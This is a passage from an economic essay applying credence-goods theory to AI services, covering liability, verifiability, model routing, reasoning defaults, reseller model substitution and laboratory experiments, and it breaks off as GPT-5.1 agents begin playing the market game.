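# Liability and verifiability in credence-goods markets, applied to AI developers

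## What a credence good is, and why AI services may be one

A credence good is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer which quality the buyer needs, often even after the sale. Car repair is the textbook case. After a repair, the owner can see that the car runs, but not whether it needed a new engine or only oil, or whether the garage fitted the part on the bill. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey that gave the field a common model, starts with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, and an owner who knows enough about cars can inspect it to judge whether it was broken.

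Doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and taxi drivers whose passengers don't know the city all sell credence goods, and AI developers may too. A company that asks a language model to summarise a contract gets a fluent summary, but often can't easily tell whether a larger model would have caught a clause that this one missed. Economists have spent some fifty years working out when sellers stay honest without supervision even though buyers can't easily judge what they bought. Their findings bear on the current dispute over whether customers' demand for safe AI systems is enough to produce them.

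In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished between search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, and experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for goods that a buyer may be unable to judge even after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. A merchant who sells a bad bottle of wine can lose the next sale, but car repair is a credence good, so a garage that replaces an engine unnecessarily may lose nothing, because the car runs and the owner is content.

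### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

A numerical example helps distinguish the possible frauds. Suppose a working car is worth 10 to its owner, a cheap repair costs the garage 2 and an expensive one 6, half of all owners need the expensive one, and diagnosis is free. The expensive repair fixes any fault, but the cheap one fixes only minor faults. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, give the example of a leaking cooler, which sometimes needs only a new gasket and sometimes has to be replaced.

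Undertreatment means supplying less than the buyer needs. The mechanic changes the gasket, and the cooler leaks again some days later. The garage has spent 2 for nothing, and the owner and garage have missed the gain of 4 they would have shared from a proper repair, so the total loss is 6. Overtreatment means supplying more than the buyer needs, when the extra costs more than the benefit it adds. The mechanic fits a new cooler where a gasket would have done, and wastes 4. Overcharging means billing for more than the seller supplied. The mechanic fits a gasket and charges for a cooler. This wastes nothing at first, since money only moves from owner to garage, but owners who fear being overcharged will put off repairs or stop coming.

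An owner can detect only undertreatment, because the car still doesn't work. An owner who got the cooler, or who needed only the gasket, drives off in a working car and learns nothing more. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also point out that overtreatment is a worry mainly where overcharging is impossible, because a garage that can bill for a cooler without fitting one has no reason to spend the extra 4.

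Sellers of credence goods often provide unnecessary services, and some overcharge. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review describes undercover visits to car mechanics in which more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. In another study, a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In a third, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, and 11% overcharged.

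### Who is the expert, and what is the treatment?

In an AI service, the buyer is the person or company that sends the request. The expert, the theory's term for the informed seller, is the developer or, if different, the company that serves the model. The treatment is whatever goes into producing the answer, and the seller can cut back on it in several places.

| What the seller can vary | Cheap treatment | Expensive treatment | When the cost falls |
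|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A smaller or older one | The largest current one | With every answer |
| Computation | Little or no reasoning before the answer | Long reasoning before the answer | With every answer |
| Checking | The answer goes straight to the user | Other models screen the request and the answer | With every answer |
| Safety work | Little training or testing for safety | Filtered training data, safety training, simulated attacks | Mostly once, before any sale |

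A router, the software that decides which of several models will answer a request, already does something close to a mechanic's diagnosis. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with one in August 2025. Fortune (2025) described a network of models, some weaker and cheaper and others stronger and more expensive, which many users had taken for a single model. That December, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers on its $5 plan, and made the fastest and cheapest model in the series their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost, while The Decoder pointed to users' dislike of waiting several minutes for an answer. Both explanations are plausible, and a user looking at a quick answer cannot tell which is right, or whether the question needed more thought.

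The seller's incentives depend on how it charges. A customer on a free or flat-rate plan pays the same whichever model answers, so the seller saves money by using a cheaper model and is tempted to undertreat. A seller that bills by the token (one of the word fragments that models read and write) can earn more from a longer answer, so it is tempted to overtreat.

In March 2026 Anthropic made a cheaper treatment the default in Claude Code, its programming tool, by lowering the reasoning effort from high to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, long reasoning had sometimes made the tool look frozen, and internal tests showed only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, with much less delay. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The change was not fraud,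 since Anthropic had announced it inside the product, but it shows how easily a seller can move most of its buyers to a cheaper treatment by changing one setting.

The closest example of overtreatment is what researchers call overthinking. The full analysis in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) covers five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

Between 41% and 52% of their reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six models. Much of their reasoning came after the point of highest accuracy, and final accuracy was 5.64 to 13.40 percentage points below that peak. Buyers who pay by the token pay for this waste, but the studies don't show whether sellers intend it, because both find the best stopping point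 in hindsight, which no seller can do while the model is running.

The clearest example of suspected overcharging involves resellers, not developers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints (a model as offered by one service), 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A failed fingerprint test is evidence of substitution but not proof. If the resellers did swap models, buyers with hard medical questions were undertreated as well as overcharged. An honest-looking seller could also swap models for only some requests, which, as *API-TAIL* (2026) notes, no single response would reveal.

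### Where the analogy strains

A mechanic diagnoses each car separately, but an AI developer sells the same trained model to all its customers. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. Some safety work recurs with each use, such as the classifiers with which Anthropic screens prompts and outputs. But before anyone buys an answer, Anthropic removes papers on dangerous viruses from its training data and trains its models on a written set of principles. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, accordingly model quality as having both a fixed cost and an extra cost per use, and they concede that an AI provider may not tailor treatment to each user as a doctor does.

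The fixed sum changes the developer's incentive to undertreat. Suppose a testing programme costs $80 million, which is only ten cents for each of 800 million users. A developer that skips the programme keeps the whole $80 million and, with one decision, undertreats every user who needed it. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, buyers work out a seller's incentives from the price list, but they can learn little from a price per answer about whether the developer spent that money a year earlier.

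The expert may also not know what it is selling. The lowered default was only one of three causes of the problems that Claude Code's users complained about in early 2026. Another was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside sellers who differ in ability or who skimp on diagnosis, because they consider such problems less specific to credence goods, but this is a large omission for AI.

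The credence-goods framework fits AI services least well on what the buyer can observe afterwards. A car owner whose repair was insufficient finds out because the car does not run, but a user who gets a wrong legal answer may never find out. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter mention a second strand of the literature that fits this case better. It covers goods such as organic food, where buyers know what they want but observe neither what they got nor the benefit from it. The same is true of an AI model's hidden safety properties and of many ordinary answers, although a programmer can test code by running it.

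In *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (2022), Biermann, Horton and Walter had 1,263 people estimate the number of dots in an image with the help of an algorithm, and found that they could not verify its quality. The algorithm counted dots only near the edges, where there were fewer, so its estimates were too low. A later version, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), reports that explaining this method made people follow the advice less but did not improve their estimates, while showing them the correct number after each round did improve them. The task was artificial and the algorithm far simpler than a language model, but the result suggests that buyers learn more from seeing outcomes, which nobody shows them for many AI answers, than from reading how a system works.

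### The argument that competition rewards safety

In *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (WIRED, December 2025), Anthropic's president makes the optimistic case: "No one says, 'We want a less safe product.'" She compares Anthropic's reports on its models' failures to a carmaker's crash tests, which may look alarming but can help sell the car once the maker has fixed the fault.

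Competition may give AI developers a reason to invest in safety. Many of their buyers are companies with customers of their own, and a model that leaks secrets or produces hate speech hurts them directly. These companies buy in bulk, can afford to compare rival models, and switch between them. Kahn reports that Microsoft used only OpenAI's models in its Copilot office software until it found that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Research on making models follow human intentions also makes them more useful at work, so a developer need not always choose between safety and sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speaks of "synergies" between the two. If all this holds, a developer that neglects safety loses business to one that doesn't, and other developers have to keep up.

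There is commercial evidence that corporate buyers value a developer's reputation for safety. By late 2025 Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and it had told investors of $3.1 billion in revenue from companies building on its models, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI. Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure, and independent safety benchmarks supported that view. But Kahn also writes that Claude won customers largely by performing better, especially at coding, and we can't tell from revenue figures how much each reason mattered. Fortune (2026) credits Anthropic's safety-first positioning with assuring corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. As with a garage's good reputation, this assurance doesn't let customers verify the quality of what they buy.

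Buyers' desire for safety does not by itself stop sellers from gaining by cheating. Every car owner in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model wants a repair that works and values it at more than it costs, but the garage may still gain by cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that prices alone can remove that gain if three conditions hold. Buyers are alike in their needs and in how much they value a solution, a buyer who gets a diagnosis stays with the same seller for the treatment, and at least one of two protections is in place. Either the buyer can see and prove what the seller supplied, as when the garage leaves the old part in the trunk, or the seller is liable for supplying too little, as when a garage gets paid only if the car runs.

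## When prices alone keep an expert seller honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer reduce the visit to the garage to a game with two problems, one minor and one major, and two treatments, one cheap and one expensive. Buyers know that something is wrong and how often such trouble turns out to be major, but only the seller, after a diagnosis, knows which problem a particular buyer has. The car repairs described earlier serve as the baseline example. An owner's benefit, before paying the bill, is as follows:

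| Repair supplied | Owner needs the cheap repair | Owner needs the expensive repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap (costs the garage 2) | 10 | 0 |
| Expensive (costs the garage 6) | 10 | 10 |

Only an owner who ends up with 0 can work out what the car needed and what the garage did.

### The game and its four assumptions

Each seller first posts a non-negotiable price for each treatment. Buyers see the prices and either pick a seller or stay at home and get nothing. The seller then diagnoses the problem, recommends a treatment, supplies one, and bills for the one it recommended. The buyer may also have to spend time or pay a fee for the visit, but this diagnosis cost is zero in the baseline example. Sellers can serve any number of customers and care only about profit, except that they treat buyers honestly when honesty and cheating would earn them the same. Buyers know what each treatment costs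 the seller.

The main result rests on four further assumptions:

- **Homogeneity:** all buyers have the same chance of having the major problem and put the same value on a solution.
- **Commitment:** a buyer who has received a recommendation must go through with treatment by that seller.
- **Liability:** a seller cannot supply the cheap treatment to a buyer who needs the expensive one.
- **Verifiability:** a seller cannot charge for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one.

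Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain that commitment also binds the seller, who must treat the buyer at the posted price even at a loss.

By Proposition 1, every buyer gets the right treatment and nothing is wasted if homogeneity and commitment hold along with liability, verifiability or both. In the baseline example, the right repair costs 4 on average, so the surplus to share is 10 minus 4, or 6 per car. The result does not depend on competition, which affects only who gets the 6. The proof has separate cases for verifiability alone, liability alone and the two together.

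### Verifiability and equal markups

Suppose that owners can prove which repair they got but have no claim if it turns out to be insufficient. The garage can't overcharge them, but it can still choose the wrong repair. It will give every car the repair with the larger margin, meaning price minus cost, regardless of its diagnosis. This incentive to ignore the diagnosis disappears only when the margins are equal. If *p* and *c* are the price and cost of the cheap repair, and *P* and *C* are those of the expensive one, the equal-markup condition is *P* − *C* = *p* − *c*.

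Since buyers know the costs, they can work all this out from the price list before they choose a garage. Suppose the price of the cheap repair is 2. If the price of the expensive repair is below 6, the garage would lose money on it, so it does only cheap repairs. Half the cars still don't run, and an owner can expect a gain of 5 minus 2, or 3. If the price is exactly 6, the garage is honest, the owner pays 4 on average for a car that certainly runs, and the expected gain rises to 6. If the price is just above 6, the garage does the expensive repair on every car, and the gain drops to about 4.

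A garage with unequal margins also earns less than it could. A garage that does only expensive repairs, at a price of 7, earns 1 per customer. If it instead charged 5 for cheap repairs and 9 for expensive ones, both margins would be 3. Owners would still pay 7 on average for a working car, and the garage would earn 3 per customer because it would stop fitting expensive parts to cars that don't need them. If it lowered those prices slightly, its customers would gain as well. Similarly, a garage that does only cheap repairs, at a price of 3, can raise its profit per customer from 1 to 4 by charging 6 and 10, which leaves owners with the same expected gain of 2.

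In general, a seller who switches to equal markups can keep the value it had been wasting as profit. With *h* for the chance of a major problem and *v* for the value of a solution, the waste per customer is (1 − *h*)(*C* − *c*) from constant overtreatment and *h*(*v* − *C* + *c*) from constant undertreatment. When sellers compete, only those with equal markups therefore attract customers, and they undercut one another until the margin reaches zero. Prices settle at 2 and 6, and owners keep the whole surplus of 6. A monopolist is just as honest but keeps the surplus for itself. It earns 6 per customer with prices of 8 and 12, against 4 if it always sells the expensive repair at 10, and 3 if it always sells the cheap one at 5. This result is Lemma 1.

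*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses the same values and costs but restricts sellers to whole-number prices and lets them hold out for some profit. Its predicted prices are 3 and 7, which give the seller 1 and the buyer 5, again a total of 6.

Lemma 1 is weak because equal margins remove the seller's reason to cheat but don't supply a reason to be honest, so the lemma depends on the assumption that an indifferent seller behaves well. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that without this assumption there are other equilibria, in which buyers avoid sellers with equal margins because they believe those sellers cheat. They regard these equilibria as implausible, since a slight feeling of guilt would be enough to make an indifferent seller honest. However, a slight dislike of the customer or of the extra work would be enough to make the same seller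 cheat.

Some real markets show signs of equal markups. Many garages set a standard time for each job and charge one hourly rate, and insurance brokers earn similar margins on different policies. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that people fear overtreatment even where they can inspect the repair and refuse to pay for a car that doesn't run. They suspect that customers themselves prevent equal markups. Few people would pay a garage as much profit on a fuse as on an engine, and a garage that asked for it would soon get a bad reputation.

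### Liability and the flat price

Now suppose owners can't tell which repair they got, but the garage must get the car running. That requirement rules out undertreatment, and the garage has no reason to overtreat when it can overcharge instead. If the two prices differ, the garage will always bill the higher one. Owners expect this and look only at the higher price, so in effect each garage has a single flat price.

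Competition pushes that price down to the average cost of the right repair, *c* + *h*(*C* − *c*), which is 4 in the baseline example. The garage loses 2 on every major fault and gains 2 on every minor one. Its income is the same whichever repair it makes, so it uses the cheapest one that works. Owners again gain 6. A monopolist would charge 10 and keep the gain of 6, but would make the same repairs (Lemma 2).

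Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example of a flat price is the health maintenance organisation, which provides American patients with care for a fixed sum. Patients complain of getting cheap treatment when they need expensive treatment, and the organisations have sought, and sometimes obtained, relief from liability. Without liability, a seller charging a flat price gains by undertreating. A monthly AI subscription is also a flat price, and it protects the subscriber only as far as the seller is liable for an insufficient result.

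As Curtis Taylor pointed out in 1995, a flat price also gives owners less reason to look after their cars, because it works as insurance.

If liability and verifiability both hold, overtreatment is the only fraud left, and it doesn't pay as long as the margin on the expensive treatment is no higher than the margin on the cheap one. This condition, Lemma 3, gives sellers more freedom in setting prices. Competitive prices of 2 and 6, 3 and 5, or 4 and 4 would all work, since each pair averages 4. A taxi ride is close to this case. The meter shows what the driver supplied, and the passenger pays on arrival. A fixed charge plus a rate per kilometre makes short trips relatively profitable, so the driver has less to gain from a detour.

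### Input and outcome

Verifiability means that the buyer can prove which treatment the seller supplied, though not whether it was the right one. Being able to establish whether the problem is gone is part of liability. A common paraphrase of Proposition 1, that expert sellers are honest if buyers can verify results, conflates the two conditions. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026), for example, cites liability and verifiability as the two institutions that matter, but then uses "the verifiability channel" for a client's ability to prove that a service failed, which belongs to liability in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's terms.

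A buyer's ability to check the outcome does not by itself keep the seller honest. The owner of a car that still won't start knows that the garage undertreated it, but if the garage keeps the money anyway, it will do the same to the next customer. Verifiability can keep the seller honest even if the buyer never learns the outcome, because the proof of Lemma 1 uses only the prices, the costs and the treatment supplied.

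Buyers of AI services can often check the quality of the work or which model did it, but not both. A programmer can run code and watch it fail without knowing which model wrote it. A company with proof that the largest model had handled its contract would still not know whether the summary was right. With that proof, though, a seller earning the same margin on every model would at least have no reason to use a smaller one. Such proof is hard to get at present because, as *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, only the provider observes the whole process that generates an answer.

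The liability assumption is also stronger than any actual law, because the model makes undertreatment impossible, while a real rule has to make it unprofitable. A garage with a flat price saves 4 each time it does the cheap repair on a car that needs the expensive one, so the penalty it expects must be at least 4. If owners can prove only half of all failures, the penalty for a proven one must be at least 8.

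### When buyers differ

Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that homogeneity, strictly speaking, never holds. How much harm this does depends on the seller's market power.

Suppose a town has a single garage and owners can verify which repair was done. Each owner privately knows the chance that their car needs the expensive repair, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the garage can post only one price list, it can do no better than prices of 6 and 10, which keep it honest because it earns the same margin of 4 on either repair. With other numbers, it might set prices so high that owners with the worst cars stay away, which is the usual harm from a monopoly.

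The garage earns more by offering two price lists instead of one. On the first, it charges 8 for the cheap repair and 12 for the expensive one, and treats owners honestly. On the second, it fits the expensive repair to any car for 10. Owners who think a major fault is less likely than not expect to pay under 10 on the honest list, so they choose it, and the rest take the flat offer. The garage's average profit rises from 4 to 5 per car. But a quarter of the owners on the flat offer get an expensive repair for a minor fault, and the total surplus falls from 6 to 5.5 per car. The garage could treat owners on the flat offer honestly too, but a second honest list cheap enough to attract them would also draw customers away from the first honest list, which is more profitable.

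The seller discriminates through the quality of its advice. Some customers pay for a real diagnosis, and the others get a standard treatment without one. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023), in *Too Much or Too Little?*, confirm that the seller overtreats when buyers differ mainly in how much the right treatment is likely to cost, and undertreats when they differ in how much they value a solution. In either case, the problem disappears if competition drives prices down to cost.

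AI buyers clearly differ. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that demand for intelligence varies widely between applications and that no single model dominates across uses. A subscription that sent every request, however simple, to the largest model would be the AI version of the flat offer. It is less clear whether AI sellers have the market power to exploit these differences. Demirer and colleagues also report frequent turnover among the leading models and developers, which suggests strong competition. But *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a study of the model marketplace OpenRouter, concludes that models differ enough for their providers to keep some pricing power.

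AI buyers also differ in expertise, which the original model leaves out. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) analyses a service that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. Users can accept the default, change it or leave. In its model, users can calculate the best amount of reasoning for the task. Some programmers may come close to that, much as some taxi passengers know the city. A user who can't judge how much reasoning a task needs is buying a credence good and has to trust the default.

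### When buyers can go elsewhere

The flat price of 4 under liability depends on owners with minor faults subsidising owners with major ones. If owners can leave after the diagnosis, a rival can end that subsidy. Suppose each visit to a garage costs the owner 1. A new garage offers the cheap repair at just under 3 and prices the expensive one so high that nobody would accept it. Because it is liable, it can't do the cheap repair on a car that needs the expensive one, so it diagnoses honestly and turns away owners with major faults.

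An owner who tries this garage first pays 1 for the visit. Half the time the owner then pays 3 for the repair, and half the time 5 for a second visit and the flat price elsewhere. The average total is 5, the same as going straight to a flat-price garage, so at slightly under 3 the newcomer attracts everyone. The old garages are left with cars that cost 6 to repair but bring in only 4, so they have to raise their price to 6. In the end some garages do only minor repairs, for 2, others do major repairs, for 6, and half of all owners pay for two diagnoses. The average owner now spends 5.5 instead of 5.

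Dulleck and Kerschbamer take this specialisation result from Asher Wolinsky and show that it requires a diagnosis cost below (1 − *h*)(*C* − *c*), which is 2 here. If a second visit costs more than that, owners stay with the first seller, and commitment holds in practice. When a rule limits what sellers may charge, another equilibrium is possible in which sellers sometimes overcharge and some buyers seek a second opinion.

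Verifiability protects the market better here because competitive prices of 2 and 6 contain no subsidy for a specialist to capture. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's claim that the honest equilibria survive without commitment under verifiability is too strong when the seller is a monopolist. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Fong and colleagues showed in 2014 that buyers' freedom to refuse can bring fraud back.

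In the baseline example, now with only a fifth of cars having a major fault, owners might have to commit to a repair before the diagnosis. A monopolist would then post prices of 9.2 for the cheap repair and 13.2 for the expensive one, and be honest. An owner who is free to leave won't pay 13.2 for a repair worth 10, so the honest monopolist can charge at most 6 and 10, and earns 4 per customer. But owners will pay 8 for a cheap repair that works four times in five, and that earns the monopolist 6 per customer. The monopolist therefore does better by giving everyone the cheap repair, which undertreats the fifth of customers with a major fault.

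A buyer who can check a recommendation is not always better off. In *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025), buyers can pay for information about whether the expert's recommendation is right. They gain nothing if checking is free, because the expert then sets prices that take the whole surplus. They also gain nothing if checking is too expensive to use, because the expert is then credible only if buyers wastefully reject some recommendations. They do best at costs in between. In Obradovits and Plaickner (2023), buyers can gamble on a cheap treatment from a fringe firm before they go to a liable expert, which can lead to overtreatment, wasted search and useless treatments. People do something similar when they try a free AI model first and pay for a better one only if the answer looks wrong, though this works only for those who can recognise a wrong answer.

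AI buyers are usually committed to a seller within a single request, but not between requests. Within a request, the service chooses a model, produces the answer and charges for it without first making a recommendation, so the user is like a taxi passenger who doesn't ask about the route. Between requests, the user can switch services, and a second opinion may cost only a few cents. Fradkin finds that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. Demirer and colleagues find that a growing share of firms use more than one model, but that most still concentrate on one and seem to be experimenting with the others.

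When a second opinion is that cheap, the failure of commitment does little damage, because the only waste in the specialised market is one extra diagnosis for each buyer with a major problem. Second opinions cost more on long tasks. If an AI agent has spent hours reading a company's code, a rival would have to repeat much of that work, so the company is nearly as tied to the agent as a car owner is to a garage that has taken the gearbox apart. Specialisation also depends on liability. The cheap garage turns away major faults because it would be liable for a bad repair, but a provider of a small model that bears no such risk can answer every request it gets.

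### When buyers don't know the seller's costs

Dulleck and Kerschbamer call it "a very strong assumption" that buyers know what each treatment costs the seller. Lemma 1 depends on this assumption because buyers can work out the seller's margin from a price only if they know the cost.

Hilger (2016), in *Why Don't People Trust Experts?*, dropped the assumption that customers know an expert's costs and found that some mistreatment then follows in a wide range of markets. Suppose two kinds of garage look the same from outside. One is better at minor repairs, with costs of 2 for a minor repair and 6 for a major one. The other is better at major repairs, with costs of 3 and 5. If all garages were honest and competitive, each would charge its own costs. But a garage with costs of 3 and 5 can copy the prices of 2 and 6. It then loses 1 on each minor repair and gains 1 on each major one, so it recommends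 the major repair to everybody. Likewise, a garage with costs of 2 and 6 can copy the prices of 3 and 5 and do only minor repairs. Car owners can't tell whether a garage's prices match its own costs or are copied from the other kind.

This difficulty affects Lemma 2 less. Under liability, buyers only need to compare flat prices, because the seller has to solve the buyer's problem regardless of its own costs.

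The assumption that costs are known may be the one that fits AI sales worst. Providers publish their prices per token, but not what a token costs them, and that cost varies with the task. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) describes a platform on which providers bid for a user's requests, and tests it with open models on mathematics problems and general questions. The margin of the cheapest provider that met the quality threshold ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the threshold. These margins come from an experimental platform, not from OpenAI or Anthropic, but a buyer who inferred a seller's incentives from its price per token could be badly wrong. The design doesn't even assume that providers know their own cost for a given task, which they learn by serving requests.

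Costs also change with the load on the seller's machines. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the cost of running a trained model depends on chips, memory bandwidth and energy, and falls as the provider processes more requests together and keeps its hardware busier, until it runs out of hardware. The load also changes what counts as an equal markup. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, drawing on work by Winand Emons, explain that a seller with idle capacity needs the same margin on each treatment to stay neutral between them, whereas a fully booked seller needs the same margin per unit of capacity. If an expensive repair takes three hours and a cheap one takes one, a busy garage that earns 1 on each will prefer three cheap repairs to one expensive one, and will be neutral only if the expensive repair earns 3.

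A fixed price per token, for answers from the same model, comes close to the rule for a busy seller. A long answer uses more capacity than a short one and earns proportionately more, so a provider whose chips are all in use gains little by padding its answers. When chips are idle at night, the same price makes every extra token profitable. Similarly, a taxi driver who takes a detour loses another fare at rush hour but almost nothing on a quiet afternoon. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that many cities have a fixed fare for the airport run. This removes the temptation to take a detour at any hour, but it relies on the passenger being able to see whether the taxi has reached the airport.

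## What happened when people and AI agents played the credence-goods game

In a laboratory, experimenters can make most of these assumptions true by giving every buyer the same chance of a major problem, announcing what each treatment costs, and holding buyers to the seller they have chosen. They can then test whether people behave as the model predicts.

In 2011 Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind, with 936 students, using the numbers from the baseline example. The students played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round, sellers posted two whole-number prices and buyers decided whether to trade. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6. A seller with a customer then learned what the customer needed, chose a treatment and sent a bill. Buyers saw their earnings after each round, so they could tell when a seller had undertreated them.

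The experimenters switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on or off, which gave 16 versions of the market. When switched on, liability ruled out undertreatment and verifiability ruled out overcharging, because the software enforced both. With reputation, buyers could recognise a seller from earlier rounds, but knew only how that seller had treated them. With competition, buyers saw all four price lists and chose among them. Without it, the software paired each buyer with one seller.

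### Liability worked and verifiability did not

With neither safeguard, a selfish seller supplies the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. A buyer who expects this does better than 1.6 only if the higher price is 3 or less. At 3 the seller earns just 1, so nobody should trade. With either safeguard, everybody should trade and every buyer should get the right treatment. The results below are for games without competition or reputation. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved, counting only gains beyond what they would get by staying out.

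| Safeguard | Prediction | Trade | Efficiency | Undertreatment of buyers with a major problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trade | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | Full trade and efficiency | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | Full trade and efficiency | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Both | Full trade and efficiency | 82% | 81% | Impossible |

Without liability, buyers earned about 1 per round and would have earned more by not trading. With liability, they earned more than 2, even though they paid higher prices. Liable sellers still overcharged in about three-quarters of the cases where they could, but this cost buyers little because the two prices were usually close together.

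Verifiability failed partly because only about 4% of price lists had the equal markups that are supposed to keep sellers honest. About 95% made undertreatment more profitable. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At these prices, the seller earns 2 more from the cheap treatment, whatever the buyer needs. The prices still look fair because an honest seller and the buyer gain equally, with 4 each from the cheap treatment and 2 each from the expensive one.

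Sellers who posted equal markups still overtreated about 40% of their customers with minor problems. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 on either treatment. A buyer with a minor problem ends up with 6 after honest treatment and 2 after overtreatment, so a seller who dislikes earning less than the customer can overtreat to make their earnings equal without losing any profit. The 40% figure probably comes from only about ten cases, because equal markups were rare.

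Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck provide better evidence in a follow-up, *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*. They set the prices themselves and classified sellers by how they treated buyers. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, fewer than a quarter of the sellers fitted the standard assumption of a selfish seller who is honest when it costs nothing. Some were kinder and others more spiteful. With equal markups, hurting a customer costs the seller nothing, so spite affects the results. With neither liability nor verifiability, the predicted outcome is already as bad as it can be, so kind sellers can only improve on it. Under liability, neither motive can change the outcome much. The only waste still possible is overtreatment, and a spiteful seller gains nothing from it, because overcharging takes the same money from the buyer and saves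 the cost of the expensive treatment.

Dulleck and colleagues concluded that asking a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk is of practically no help, although two of them had opened their survey with that advice. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports a similar result from a later experiment, in which Americans recruited online played a single round with competing sellers. These sellers posted equal markups more often, but about 65% of buyers traded whether or not they could verify the treatment, compared with nearly 80% under liability.

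### Honest sellers, reputation and competition

In the 2011 experiment, 27% of sellers gave every customer the right treatment even with no safeguard, and 16% did so under verifiability. This is more honesty than the model allows for, but it cost sellers little. At the observed rate of trade, a typical seller had about seven customers, of whom three or four needed the expensive treatment, and treating each of them properly cost the seller one euro. Some sellers who always gave the right treatment must also have overcharged, since sellers without safeguards did so in 88% of the cases where they could. More than a quarter of sellers with no safeguard, and 39% under verifiability, gave every customer the cheap treatment.

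Reputation made buyers more willing to trade but did not improve their treatment. In the market with no safeguards or competition, it raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment hardly changed, going from 53% to 56%. Only sellers earned more. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that buyers who could recognise a seller became too trusting.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer found no systematic effect of reputation in the wider literature. In one study they review, an undercover customer told some garages that he was new in town and looking for a reliable mechanic, and told others that he was about to leave. The garages that could hope for a regular customer charged about 37% less for the diagnosis, but their repairs, which are harder for a customer to judge than a fee, were no better.

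Competition lowered prices by about 2 and increased trade in every version of the market. Its effect on efficiency depended on the safeguards:

| Safeguard | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

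With no safeguards, competition led more buyers to trade, at lower prices, and most of those with major problems got the cheap treatment, almost exactly as the model predicts. Verifiability, however, looks much better with competition than without it. AI developers compete and their customers know who they are, so the last column is the closest to their market, and there verifiability raised efficiency from 14% to 46%. Verifiability therefore has some use, but even there sellers undertreated 36% of the buyers with major problems, and liability did far better.

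Price competition can also weaken reputation. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, let sellers build reputations and found significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain that under price competition, customers returned more readily to sellers who had undertreated them, and low prices made a good reputation less valuable. Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, likewise found that buyers gave too little weight to sellers' reputation for quality when sellers competed on price. The studies of real markets that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review had mixed results. German garages were less likely to cheat when they had more rivals nearby, but Swiss dentists recommended as much unnecessary treatment whether they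 had many rivals nearby or few.

### Language models as buyers and sellers

Erlei and Meub had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play all eight roles. Sellers competed for buyers, as in the right-hand half of the table above, and earned nothing if they attracted none. Each seller either had no stated objective or was told to maximise its own payoff, care only about fairness between itself and the buyer, or maximise their total payoff. Some markets lasted one round and others lasted 16. In the 16-round markets, each agent could read a record of its own past results.

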